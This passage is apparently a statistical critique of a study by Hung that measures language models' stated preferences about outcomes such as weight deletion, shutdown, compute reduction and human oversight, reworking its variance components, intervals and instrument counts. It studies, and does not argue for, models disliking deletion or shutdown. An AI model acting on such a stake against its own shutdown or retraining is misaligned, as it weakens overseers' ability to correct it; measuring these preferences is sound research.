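| Parallel instances | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.255 | 0–0.91 |
| Capability restriction | 0.018 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0–0.91 |
| Retirement timing | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0–0.89 |
| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.000 | 0 to at most 0.88 |
| Compute reduction | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.000 | 0 to at most 0.88 |
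| Exiting distress | 0.000 | 0.326 | 0.000 | 0 to at most 0.88 |
| Memory continuity | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.000 | 0 to at most 0.88 |

Hung compares the coefficients with two conventional standards, 0.80 for decisions about an individual case and 0.70 for research. Human oversight meets the first, and criticism and successor properties meet the second. Hung concludes that the outcomes differ widely, as predicted before the run, and that a different instrument would reproduce the result only for human oversight.

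The intervals are wide because each analysis compares just five models. The model mean square has 4 degrees of freedom and the model-by-instrument mean square has 16. Shavelson and Webb describe simulations by Smith in which estimates of the variance between persons had large sampling errors unless there were at least 800 observations. Each of Hung's single-outcome analyses has 125 observations.

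To calculate an interval, let *G* be the true coefficient. The expected model mean square is 1/(1 − *G*) times the expected model-by-instrument mean square. The observed ratio is this true ratio multiplied by a random number, which follows an F distribution with 4 and 16 degrees of freedom if the effects and the noise are normally distributed. That number lies between 0.116 and 3.73 in 95 per cent of studies. For an observed coefficient *g*, the limits are therefore

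1 − 3.73(1 − *g*) and 1 − 0.116(1 − *g*).

For human oversight, 1 − *g* is 0.106, which gives limits of 0.60 and 0.99. So the models probably differ in how they regard oversight, but the data don't establish that the coefficient exceeds 0.80. If there were no consistent differences, a coefficient this high would occur about four times in 10,000. Oversight is the best of 15 outcomes, but testing that many can't explain a result this unlikely. It can more easily explain the results for criticism and successor properties, where the corresponding probabilities are about 1.5 and 2 per cent.

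Hung's remark about a different instrument also needs a qualification, because the figure of 0.894 applies to averages over five instruments. For a single instrument with five replicates, the same components give 0.63 (calculated here).

### How easily chance produces a negative component

The model component is negative when the observed ratio of mean squares is below 1, which happens when the random number is below 1 − *G*. With 4 and 16 degrees of freedom, the probability has a simple form. Writing *x* for (1 − *G*)/(5 − *G*),

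P(negative) = 1 − (1 − *x*)⁹ − 9*x*(1 − *x*)⁸.

If the true component is zero, *G* is 0, *x* is 0.2 and the probability is 56 per cent. The probability is 26 per cent if *G* is 0.5 and 13 per cent if *G* is 0.7. An outcome whose true coefficient meets Hung's research standard would therefore get a coefficient of 0.000 in about one study in eight. With 20 models and the same instruments and replicates, the probability for a *G* of 0.5 would fall from 26 to about 5 per cent (all figures calculated here).

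If all 15 outcomes had a true coefficient of 0.5, we would expect about four of them (15 × 0.26) to give negative estimates, and Hung found four. Treating the outcomes as independent, the highest coefficient would also have about a one in seven chance of reaching 0.894. The spread of the coefficients from 0.000 to 0.894 is therefore weak evidence that some outcomes can be measured more dependably than others.

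There is stronger evidence that the instruments disagree more about some outcomes than others. The model-by-instrument mean square is 11 times as large for weight deletion as for criticism. With 16 degrees of freedom each, a difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance if the scores are normally distributed, but a few odd answers might produce it. Suppose that in Gemini's nearly flat exchange-rate slab, the five scores for weight deletion were all the same positive number and the other 70 scores were zero. Standardising would then give weight deletion a score of +3.7 in that slab. That score could produce a model-by-instrument component of about 0.56 (calculated here), most of the published 0.683, even if every other score for weight deletion were zero. The raw responses would show whether anything like this happened.

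### What "no separable variance" means

Hung's abstract overstates the result when it says that on four outcomes "no variance separates one model from another." The models differ over weight deletion on individual instruments, and according to the published components they differ more there than on any other outcome. Hung finds no sign, however, that these differences persist when the instrument changes. Hung's later wording, that these five instruments cannot separate the models on these outcomes, is more accurate.

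Hung acknowledges that a zero also does not mean the models are indifferent. If all five models disliked deletion strongly and equally, the model component would be zero, and the dislike would appear only in the outcome component of the main analysis. A company deciding whether to preserve old weights might care more about that shared dislike than about which model dislikes deletion most.

Four of the 15 model components were negative and published as zeros, but their sum can be recovered. The average of the 15 unaltered components must equal the sum of the model component and the preference signal in the main analysis, −0.0019 + 0.0279 = 0.0260. The 15 components therefore add up to about 0.39, and since the 11 positive ones add up to 0.517, the four negative ones must add up to about −0.13. For these four outcomes together, the model mean squares are about 0.64 times the model-by-instrument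 mean squares. If each outcome had that ratio, its interval would run from 0 to 0.82 (calculated here). The data are compatible both with no consistent difference between models and with a difference that five instruments measure rather well.

### Six ways of handling a negative estimate

Analysts can handle a negative estimate in several ways, which don't all give the same answer. An invented study has four models, two instruments, six outcomes and five replicates. The analyst has centred every slab and left out the three rows that centring empties. The mean squares are 32 for outcome, 4 for model by outcome, 26 for instrument by outcome, 6 for the three-way interaction and 1 for replicates. The estimated preference signal is then (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

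| Remedy | Preference signal | Three-way | Instrument by outcome | Outcome | Instrument dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the negative value | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Set it to zero, keep the raw value in later equations | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Set it to zero and carry the zero forward | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Drop the term and refit | None | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 1 |
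| Constrained likelihood | 0 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 1 |

The sixth remedy, a Bayesian prior, gives a range of answers and comes last.

Only the raw value is unbiased. If the true signal is zero, negative estimates from some studies cancel positive ones from others, so averaging many studies gives the right answer. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating heritability of survival traits using censored multiple variance component model*, leave their estimates unconstrained because such estimates are unbiased in the ideal case. However, a negative estimate can't be interpreted as a variance, and the instrument dependence comes out at 1.25, which makes no sense as a share.

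Robert Brennan, a specialist in generalisability theory, recommends setting the negative estimate to zero but using the raw value in the remaining equations. This biases only the altered component, and always upwards, because the analyst raises estimates that are too low but doesn't lower those that are too high. Across Hung's outcomes, setting the four negative estimates to zero raises the average model component from 0.026 to 0.034, or by about a third (calculated here).

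Cronbach and colleagues proposed carrying the zero forward into every equation higher in the table. In the example, the outcome mean square contains ten times the preference signal. Carrying the zero forward changes that term from −2 to 0, which leaves less of the mean square for the outcome component and lowers it from 0.20 to 0.15. The method therefore biases the outcome component downwards as well as the preference signal upwards. Shavelson and Webb point out that substituting zero in effect adopts a simpler model and admits that the original was wrong. Gelman gives formulas both for replacing negative values at each step up the table and for solving all the equations together and then setting negative values to zero. For Hung's model component, carrying the zero forward would give −0.0054 instead of −0.0019 (calculated here). Both become zero, and the preference signal doesn't depend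 on those rows.

Dropping the term also changes other estimates, because its sum of squares is pooled with another row's. In the example, the model-by-outcome and three-way rows have 15 degrees of freedom each, so their combined mean square is the average of the two, which is 5. The three-way component falls to (5 − 1)/5 = 0.80 and the instrument-by-outcome component rises to 1.05. Since analysts drop the term only when its mean square is low, doing so biases the three-way and outcome components downwards and the instrument-by-outcome component upwards. It is also risky if the term's true variance is small but not zero. Iowa State University warns that without the container term, the barley analysis treats each plant as an independent test of the treatment. Gelman objects that setting an uncertain variance to zero makes the estimated effects look more precise than they are.

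Software often removes negative estimates automatically. *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components* (Thompson, 1962) used restricted maximum likelihood to remove them, and the procedure that SAS describes sets them to zero when the user chooses a likelihood method. In the mailing-list discussion, Bates (2010) confirms that the R packages lme4 and nlme do not allow negative variance estimates either. In the example, the constrained method gives the same numbers as dropping the term, and therefore the same biases. But a reader who sees only the zero can't tell whether the raw estimate was just below zero or far below it.

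### Why a zero forces instrument dependence to 1

Every remedy in the table except reporting the raw value gives an instrument dependence of exactly 1, because the ratio becomes V(*mio*)/(V(*mio*) + 0) when the preference signal is zero. The size of the three-way component, V(*mio*), then has no effect on the result. The same happens in Hung's single-outcome analyses, which use the model-by-instrument component instead of the three-way component. All four outcomes with a truncated model component have a published dependence of 1.000, although their model-by-instrument components range from 0.188 to 0.683.

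If memory continuity had a true coefficient of 0.5 and the published model-by-instrument and replicate components were correct, its true dependence would be about 0.79. There would still be a 26 per cent chance of publishing 1.000 (calculated here), which a reader could easily take as an unusually certain result. For these outcomes, it would be better to give the raw component and an interval and leave the ratio blank.

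### Priors on variances

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of each variance, and uses the data to update it. The updated distribution, called the posterior, describes how plausible each value is given the data. If the prior allows only positive values, the variance estimates can't be negative.

This doesn't help much if the analyst reports only the most probable value. Shavelson and Webb describe such a method by Fyans, which divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom plus two and combines mean squares that are in the wrong order. In the invented study, this method would again estimate the preference signal as zero. Gelman shows a posterior distribution that peaks at zero but still allows large values, and recommends averaging over the whole distribution instead of picking the peak.

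For the invented study, a prior that treats all standard deviations as equally likely gives the preference signal a posterior mean of about 0.12, with a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds about 0.46. The three-way component has a mean of 0.87, and instrument dependence calculated from the two means is 0.88. If the prior instead treats all values of the signal's variance as equally likely, the signal's mean roughly doubles, to about 0.25. (These figures are calculated here from the model-by-outcome and three-way mean squares, with the replicate variance fixed at 1.) The choice of prior thus strongly affects the result in the cases where the analyst most needs help, as Gelman also warns, so an analyst who uses this remedy should report results under more than one prior. The posterior mean is also always positive, so it is too high when the true signal is zero.

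A positive-only prior also makes it hard to test whether there is any signal at all. Vieira, Zhao and Mulder (2024) point out in *To Vary or Not To Vary* that an interval for a variance never contains zero if the model permits only positive values. They describe an alternative that returns to the covariance reading by averaging the individual effects out of the model, which turns the variance into a covariance that may be negative. The analyst can then check whether the interval includes zero and calculate the probability that the component is positive. The calculations can be difficult because the components must still imply a possible set of correlations among the scores, and Vieira and colleagues know of the method only for a few specific kinds of model.

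## How much of the preference signal depends on the instrument

In Hung's data, the preference signal is 0.0279 and the three-way component is 0.1963. Instrument dependence is the three-way component's share of the two together:

instrument dependence = V(*mio*) / (V(*mio*) + V(*mo*)) = 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876.

The ratio would be 0 if the models differed in the same way on every instrument, and 1 if none of their differences carried over from one instrument to another. Subtracting the five models' average forced-choice scores from GPT's leaves what is distinctive about GPT on that instrument, and the same can be done for the numerical ramp. The ratio implies that, without replicate noise, two such sets of distinctive scores would correlate at about 1 − 0.876 = 0.12, averaged over models and pairs of instruments (calculated here).

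### What the ratio leaves out

The two components make up only 21 per cent of the total variance, so the ratio doesn't mean that 87.6 per cent of a measured preference comes from the prompt. The ratio leaves out the ordering of outcomes that all models share (17.9 per cent of the variance), how that ordering varies between instruments (29.7 per cent) and replicate noise (31.1 per cent). Because the ratio leaves out noise, more replicates would make the estimate more precise but would not lower it.

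Hung uses the figure to argue that nobody should claim that a model prefers one outcome to another without naming the instrument. But such a claim concerns one model's whole ordering, including the part it shares with other models. If every model puts free time above deletion on every instrument, then GPT prefers free time to deletion, even though this adds nothing to the preference signal. For a single model's whole ordering, the share that changes with the instrument is

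(0.3124 + 0.1963) / (0.1883 + 0.3124 + 0.0279 + 0.1963) = 0.70

(calculated here). That is still high enough to support Hung's advice. The 0.876 applies to claims about how models differ from one another.

### The null floor

It is hard to judge a ratio of 0.876 without knowing what the analysis returns when the instruments make no difference. This value is the null floor, and Hung estimated it by simulation:

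1. Give each of five simulated models one planted profile, with a utility for each of the 15 outcomes.
2. Have each simulated model answer through all five instruments, five times each, always from the same planted profile.
3. Score the answers as in the real study, with 30 comparisons for a Thurstonian fit and five levels for a ramp.
4. Standardise the scores, estimate the variance components and calculate instrument dependence.
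5. Repeat all this with new data until there are 200 simulated studies.

Instrument dependence averaged 0.278 across the 200 simulated studies, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442. The value in the real study is higher than in any of the simulated ones. If the simulation matched the real study in everything except the instrument effect, the probability of a value this high would be about 0.5 per cent or less.

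The floor is well above zero even though the simulated instruments agree. The analysis estimates and subtracts ordinary replicate noise, so the cause must be errors that recur across replicates. Hung cites the unequal precision of the scoring rules, since a noisier instrument produces flatter profiles after standardising. But flattening would have to be severe to produce a ratio of 0.278 by itself. For example, three of the five instruments would need profiles only about a third as wide as those of the other two (calculated here). Coarse scoring probably contributes too. A five-level ramp tends to give two similar outcomes the same score every time, whereas forced choice may separate them, and the analysis counts that difference as disagreement between instruments.

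### When the models resemble one another

Instrument dependence also rises as models become more similar, even with the same instruments. The preference signal shrinks, so any error left in the three-way component makes up a larger share of the total. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, describes the same effect in psychology. A test with a given measurement error can be less reliable among university students than among everyone their age, because the students differ less from one another.

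The floor therefore depends on how similar the planted profiles were. Correlations between the averaged profiles of the five real models range from 0.62 (DeepSeek and GPT) to 0.95 (GLM and Kimi). Hung simulated the right number of models but does not say whether their profiles were as similar as those of the real models. The simulation code in Hung's repository should show this.

Suppose Hung drew each planted profile independently, with a variance of 1. A floor of 0.278 then corresponds to an error variance of about 0.385, because 0.385/(0.385 + 1) = 0.278. If the profiles instead correlate at *r*, only 1 − *r* of their variance distinguishes the simulated models, and the same error variance gives a floor of 0.385/(0.385 + 1 − *r*).

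| Correlation between planted profiles | Average floor if the error stays the same |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 |

The real correlations average 0.77, but noise and instrument effects lower them. The published components imply a correlation of 0.1883/(0.1883 + 0.0279) = 0.87 without these effects. A floor of 0.95 would be higher than Hung's result (all figures calculated here).

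These floors are pessimistic, because similar models tend to produce similar errors. An instrument that flattens every model's profile by half also halves the differences between the models, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Only errors specific to one model on one instrument keep their size as the models become more alike. As calculated in an earlier section, such errors can add at most about 0.023 to the three-way component if the models share one ordering and noise varies from slab to slab, with every reliability between 0.5 and 0.9. Hung's result would therefore probably hold in a better simulation. But if the planted profiles were unrelated, the gap between 0.365 and 0.876 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

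### What a matched simulation needs

The null hypothesis of no instrument effect allows many situations, since the models may be similar or dissimilar and the data may be more or less noisy. Theiler and Prichard explain in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing* that an analyst can simulate any one of these situations if the test statistic is pivotal, meaning that it has the same distribution in all of them. Otherwise, the simulated data have to match the real data in the relevant respects.

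Their example is a test of whether data follow a normal distribution, based on the average fourth power of the observations. This statistic isn't pivotal, because it depends on the spread of the data. When they simulated normal data using the estimated mean and variance, a test designed to give false positives 5 per cent of the time gave almost none. It also often failed to detect non-normal data. When they rescaled every simulated data set to have exactly the mean and variance of the original, the test performed about as well as one based on a pivotal statistic. The mismatch in their example made the test reject normality too rarely, but planting dissimilar profiles in Hung's simulation would make the test there detect an instrument effect too often.

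A matched version of Hung's simulation would use five profiles as similar to one another as the real models' profiles are, give each slab as much noise as its real counterpart, and include the shifts that an instrument causes equally in all models. Hung's simulation has no instrument effects, so it tests whether the instruments matter at all, whereas instrument dependence concerns only the shifts that differ between models. With the shared shifts included, two models' noise-free profiles on the same instrument would correlate at about 0.95 (calculated here), which is the least favourable case in the table.

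The analyst should shrink the differences between the real models' average scores before planting those scores in a simulation. *Bootstrap test procedure for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (2023) requires the values behind a simulation to satisfy the null hypothesis, and the raw averages don't. Averaging over five instruments leaves a fifth of the three-way variance in the profiles, along with some noise, and together these account for about 65 per cent of the differences between the averaged profiles (calculated here). Without shrinkage, the planted models would differ too much and the floor would be too low.

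With only five models, it is uncertain how much similarity between them to assume. *MSTest* (2024), a software package for statistical models that switch between regimes, includes a test for such cases, in which the analyst searches the unknown values consistent with the null hypothesis for the combination least favourable to the finding. Here, the analyst could simulate studies across a range of correlations and noise levels, find the 95th percentile for each combination, and compare the highest with 0.876. If that percentile were below 0.876, the similarity of the models could not explain the result.

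### Thirteen recomputations

Hung also recalculated instrument dependence 13 times, each time changing one part of the analysis.

| Change | Instrument dependence |
|---|---|
| Leave out one instrument (five versions) | 0.813–0.934 |
| Leave out one model (five versions) | 0.784–0.925 |
| Leave out the four outcomes that don't come in intensities | 0.777 |
| Recover answers from truncated responses | 0.879 |
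| Calculate switch points by logistic regression | 0.909 |

The logistic version is the least comparable because it loses 30 per cent of the scores and drops two instruments and three models.

Leaving out the four outcomes makes the largest change. Weight deletion is presumably one of them, and removing it should lower the ratio noticeably, because it alone accounts for a quarter of the summed model-by-instrument variance in the analysis of single outcomes (calculated here). 0.777 is the better figure for a reader who doubts that words such as "mild" can grade these outcomes.

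All 13 values lie between 0.777 and 0.934, but this range isn't a confidence interval. A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated studies, and *Estimating ratio of variance components in a balanced one-way random effect model* (2026) compares methods for calculating intervals partly by this standard. Hung's recomputations reuse the same answers. Any two versions that each leave out one model share three of their four models, so they differ less than two studies with newly chosen models would.

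The jackknife is a method that corrects for this overlap. Li (2023), in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*, gives a procedure that is equivalent to

standard error = √( (*n* − 1)/*n* × Σ(estimate without *j* − mean of these estimates)² ).

The lowest and highest estimates for the five models are 0.784 and 0.925. Even if the other three estimates were halfway between them, the standard error would be 0.09. An error of 0.18 in Hung's figure would therefore not be surprising, although the true ratio can't exceed 1 (calculated here).

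The F distribution gives a similar result. It also gave the intervals for single outcomes, and *Do I Even Need a Multilevel Model?* (2026) uses it for a similar ratio. For Hung's model-by-outcome and three-way rows, the observed ratio is 2.007/1.309 = 1.53, with 56 and 224 degrees of freedom, so the true ratio lies between about 1.04 and 2.38. If the other components are held at their estimates, the preference signal lies between 0.002 and 0.072, and instrument dependence between 0.73 and 0.99 (calculated here). The models' differences therefore probably depend mostly on the instrument, but the third decimal place of 0.876 is not meaningful.

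*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, instead uses the bootstrap to calculate intervals for its variance components, with 2,000 random resamples of its model-and-prompt combinations. Li found the bootstrap the most dependable of four methods across different kinds of data, but those simulations had 100 persons and 20 items. With five models, about 96 per cent of resamples contain at least one model twice (calculated here). Two copies of the same model don't differ, so most resamples would understate the preference signal.

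### Where the instruments disagree

Hung averaged each instrument's scores over all eight models and correlated these profiles across the 15 outcomes. Forced choice and self-prediction correlate at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps correlate at 0.86. The first pair does not agree with the ramps. Forced choice correlates at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal one.

Hung's conclusion that instruments agree within a family but not across families is about averages over models, and most of what these averages contain is not part of instrument dependence. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* explains the distinction psychologists draw between the normative part of a person's profile, which follows the group average, and the distinctive part. Averaging over models keeps the normative part and removes most of the distinctive part. In an average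 over eight models, the instrument-by-outcome variance is still 0.312, but the three-way variance falls to 0.196/8 = 0.025 (calculated here, using the components from the five-model analysis).

The correlations therefore mainly show whether two instruments rank the outcomes in the same order for models as a group. Forced choice and self-prediction could both rank free time first and still give different results for whether GPT or Kimi likes it more. Finding the source of the 0.876 would require subtracting the average profile on each instrument from each model's scores on that instrument, and correlating the remainders across instruments. Hung doesn't report this calculation, although the raw responses would allow it.

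With only fifteen outcomes, the correlations are also imprecise. If we treat the outcomes as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.51 to 0.52, and the one around −0.29 runs from −0.70 to 0.26 (calculated here). The second interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that the verbal ramp reverses the forced-choice ordering. They also don't rule out moderate agreement between families. The contrast with 0.99 and 0.86 is much clearer, because both intervals lie well below those values.

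### A possible sign error in the ramps

The other negative correlation, between the verbal ramp and self-prediction, adds almost no evidence because self-prediction and forced choice are almost perfectly correlated (0.99). Since forced choice correlates with the verbal ramp at −0.29, self-prediction's correlation with the verbal ramp must lie between about −0.45 and −0.12 (calculated here, allowing for rounding).

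Reversed scores on the verbal ramp could explain both negative correlations, as Hung concedes, but a complete reversal of that ramp alone is unlikely. Correcting it would change the verbal ramp's correlation with the numerical ramp from 0.86 to −0.86, even though the two ramps use nearly the same game.

If both ramps shared an error, their results would still agree. Such an error could arise in the prompts for favourable outcomes, because Mikaelson et al. and Keeling et al. both attach the reward to option 2, which reverses the meaning of a late switch. Leaving out one instrument at a time wouldn't reveal the error, because the other ramp would still contain it.

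A complete reversal of both ramps doesn't fit well either. If all five instruments agreed, reversing two of them would leave four of the ten pairs in agreement and make six exact opposites. The average agreement would be (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, making the estimated preference signal negative, whereas Hung's is positive. A sign error in only the favourable outcomes is harder to rule out. Mixing correctly and wrongly signed outcomes can produce a correlation near zero, so the 0.01 for the numerical ramp does not independently confirm that the families disagree. Hung could test for such an error by recalculating the ratio without the two ramps, and again without the favourable outcomes.

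### Llama and Hermes

Hung also correlated the models' profiles, averaged over instruments and replicates. GLM and Kimi correlate at 0.95, but much of that reflects the ordering that most of the models share. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracts the average profile before comparing partners, because two people can appear alike merely by both being typical. Subtracting the average of the five models makes their differences add up to zero for every outcome, so if the five sets of differences are equally large, their correlations average −0.25 rather than zero.

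Llama and Hermes share base weights, but their preference profiles correlate at only 0.05, which suggests that base weights don't determine preferences. Llama's profile correlates more strongly with those of DeepSeek (0.60), GLM (0.58) and GPT (0.57), none of which uses its weights. Hung had predicted that shared weights would not produce a shared profile, and describes the result as consistent with that prediction but not enough to establish it.

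Hermes gave valid answers to only 37 per cent of its calls, and it correlates at no more than 0.26 with any other model. A low correlation can come from noise or from real disagreement. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* separates the two by splitting the measurements in each profile into halves. A profile whose halves agree poorly with each other can't agree well with anything else, so the method divides the correlation between two profiles by a measure of how well the halves of each agree.

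Spearman's older formula similarly divides the observed correlation by √(reliability 1 × reliability 2). Suppose Llama's profile has a reliability of 0.9 and Hermes's only 0.2. The corrected correlation is 0.05/√0.18 = 0.12, which is still low. But with 15 outcomes, the 95 per cent interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. Correcting the upper limit gives 0.55/√0.18 = 1.30, so even perfect agreement would be possible (calculated here). *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports the same instability in a small simulation, where the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

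Missing scores may also distort the comparison if Hermes has more of them on some instruments than on others, because its average and Llama's would then cover different mixes of instruments. A fairer comparison would use only the instrument-outcome pairs with scores from both models, and would split the replicates to measure the noise.

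## How reliable a preference profile is, and how many instruments it takes

Instrument dependence describes scores from a single instrument. When a study averages over several instruments, the three-way effects and replicate noise partly cancel out, so signal makes up a larger share of the variance. The generalisability coefficient is that share for the averaged scores. Hung uses it to work out how many instruments a dependable measurement would need.

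### Deriving the coefficient

When a study averages over five instruments and five replicates, the differences between the models' orderings have an expected variance of V(*mo*) + V(*mio*)/5 + V(*e*)/25, as shown earlier. Only the first term is signal. With *I* instruments and *R* replicates, therefore,

coefficient = V(*mo*) / (V(*mo*) + V(*mio*)/*I* + V(*e*)/(*IR*)).

Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, derives the corresponding ratio for people answering test questions. The instrument-by-outcome component is missing because it cancels when one compares models. For five instruments and five replicates, the published components give

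0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.03926 + 0.01312) = 0.348.

According to Brennan, such a coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between two measurements that use different samples of instruments. If two laboratories each tested these models with five new instruments, their estimates of what is distinctive about each model would correlate at about 0.35.

Brennan also advises reporting the size of the error alongside the coefficient. Here the standard deviation of the error is 0.23, measured in slab standard deviations, while that of the true differences is 0.17. Anand converts the error into a minimum detectable difference, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For Hung's design this is 0.63, so two models' average scores for an outcome would have to differ by at least that much to be distinguished from error. The typical true difference between two models is about 0.24 (all calculated here).

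With one instrument and one replicate, the coefficient falls to 0.0279/0.5521 = 0.051. Hung concludes that a single-instrument study reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. That is too harsh on the published studies, which generally asked each question more than once. But unlimited replicates would remove only the noise term, leaving

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 1 − 0.876 = 0.124.

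Repeating one instrument, however many times, cannot raise the coefficient above this ceiling. Anand finds the same kind of limit when a language model grades the answers of other systems. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 test items to match the reliability of two judges with 30 items. On MT-Bench, where the pool was nine judges of varying quality, a single judge's reliability would not have risen above 0.600 with any number of items.

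### The decision study

A decision study uses the same components to predict the coefficient for designs that nobody has run. The figures for 1, 5 and 10 replicates are Hung's, and the last column was calculated for this report.

| Instruments | 1 replicate | 5 replicates | 10 replicates | Unlimited replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 | 0.415 |
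| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| 20 | 0.516 | 0.681 | 0.709 | 0.740 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.850 |

With five instruments and five replicates, the coefficient is 0.348. Doubling the replicates raises it to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead raises it to 0.516 and requires no more scores than doubling the replicates.

The easiest way to find how many instruments a target coefficient requires is to use the ratio of signal to error, which grows in proportion to the number of instruments. A coefficient of 0.80 means that the signal is four times the error. With five replicates, each instrument adds 0.0279/(0.1963 + 0.3279/5) = 0.1065 to the ratio, so the study needs 4/0.1065 = 37.5, or 38 instruments. By the same method, Hung gets 9.4 instruments for a coefficient of 0.50, 21.9 for 0.70 and 84.5 for 0.90. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 takes more than twice as many instruments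 because the required ratio rises from four to nine.

More replicates would help only a little. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 takes 38 instruments with five replicates each, and would still take 29 with unlimited replicates. With a single replicate it would take 76 instruments, but only 76 scores per model and outcome instead of 190. For a fixed total of 25 scores, the coefficient is 0.118 with one instrument, 0.348 with five and 0.571 with 25 (all calculated here).

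Brennan gives an example from education with the same pattern. Students in the California Assessment Program carried out five science tasks, and raters scored their work. With one rater, the coefficient was 0.70. A second rater would have raised it only to 0.72, but five more tasks would have raised it to 0.82. Students differed in which tasks they did well, and scoring the same five tasks again does not reduce that source of error. The Spearman-Brown formula, the classical rule for predicting the reliability of a longer test, gives 0.82 in both cases because it assumes that extra observations reduce every source of error.

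Anand likewise found that running each judge once was the best use of every budget examined. But those judges already existed, whereas a new preference instrument needs a prompt, a scoring rule and a check of its signs, which may take far more effort than running a few thousand extra calls. The first study with a new set of instruments also needs replicates to estimate the noise.

### How uncertain the coefficient is

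Hung gives no interval for the coefficient or for the number of instruments. The mean squares reconstructed earlier provide one. The model-by-outcome mean square estimates 25 times the coefficient's denominator, and the three-way mean square estimates 25 times the error in it. The coefficient is therefore

1 − 1.31/2.01 = 1 − 1/*F*, where *F* = 2.01/1.31 = 1.53.

Without any signal, an *F* this large would occur in about 1.6 per cent of studies.

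When people answer a set of test items, the same formula gives Cronbach's alpha, the best-known measure of reliability in psychology. Feldt's method for finding an interval for alpha therefore works here too. It is the method behind the earlier intervals for single outcomes. With 56 and 224 degrees of freedom, the random factor in the observed *F* lies between 0.641 and 1.479 in 95 per cent of studies. Since 1/*F* is 0.652, the limits for the coefficient are

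1 − 1.479 × 0.652 = 0.04 and 1 − 0.641 × 0.652 = 0.58.

*How much habituation is enough?*, which presents software for behavioural research, also derives its intervals for reliability from F ratios.

Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 14 instruments at the upper limit and more than 500 at the lower limit. The 38 in Hung's abstract is the best single estimate, but the data barely constrain it.

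Feldt's interval assumes that the three-way effects and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with the same variances for every outcome. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* cites simulations in which unequal variances distorted the F test more than non-normal data did, even in balanced designs. Hung's variances are very unequal, because the instruments' results differ much more for weight deletion than for criticism. A standard correction reduces the degrees of freedom to about 41 and 165. The probability of an *F* this large if there were no signal then rises to about 3 per cent, and the lower limit of the interval falls to zero.

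Other methods give similar results.

| Method | 95% interval | Instruments for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| F distribution (Feldt) | 0.04 to 0.58 | 14 to about 550 |
| F distribution, corrected for unequal variances | 0 to 0.61 | 13 to no upper limit |
| Parametric bootstrap | 0 to 0.56 | 16 to no upper limit |
| Estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 0.07 to 0.62 | 12 to about 250 |

All these figures were calculated for this report. The parametric bootstrap, which Anand used, simulates new studies from the estimated components and takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting coefficients. Gelman recommends a simulation that multiplies each row's variance by its degrees of freedom and divides it by a random draw from a chi-square distribution. For this coefficient, Gelman's method gives exactly Feldt's interval. The last method in the table is the simplest but the least suitable, because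 it assumes that the estimate is equally likely to err in either direction. *Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients* found that standard errors for reliability work best in larger samples and for values not too close to the limits of the scale.

A bootstrap that resamples the actual data would avoid assuming normality, but Li found that the right choice of what to resample differs by variance component. Resampling only persons gave an accurate standard error for the variance between persons, whereas resampling persons and items together gave one roughly twice as large. The generalisability coefficient combines several components, so no single choice suits all of them. With only five models and five instruments to resample, I would trust the F distribution more.

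### Different claims need different coefficients

The object of measurement is the thing whose differences count as signal. For the coefficient of 0.348, it is the way a model's profile differs from other models' profiles. Someone who asks which outcomes GPT ranks higher has a different object of measurement, GPT's whole ordering. The shared ordering then counts as signal and the instrument-by-outcome component as error:

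(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65.

Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would then take 11 instruments instead of 38. The table compares three kinds of claim, with five replicates unless otherwise stated (calculated here).

| Claim | Signal | Five instruments | One instrument, unlimited replicates | Instruments for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT likes free time more than Kimi does | Model by outcome | 0.35 | 0.12 | 38 |
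| GPT prefers free time to shutdown | Outcome and model by outcome | 0.65 | 0.30 | 11 |
| Language models prefer free time to shutdown | Outcome | 0.71 | 0.35 | 9 |

The third row assumes averages over five models and counts differences between models as error.

Anthropic's commitment to question a model before retiring it concerns that model's own wishes, so the second row applies. The first row applies when a researcher wants to know which of two models objects more to shutdown, or whether further training changed a model's preferences. Hung applies the figure of 38 to any "dependable claim about a single model's preference profile", but it is right only for claims about how the model differs from others.

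The 0.65 is also uncertain, with an approximate interval from 0.38, which corresponds to 33 instruments, to 0.84, which corresponds to 4. In Hung's design, a model's average scores for two outcomes would have to differ by about 0.94 slab standard deviations to stand out from the error, but the typical true difference is about 0.66 (calculated here). Most pairs of outcomes are therefore too close to rank confidently with five instruments.

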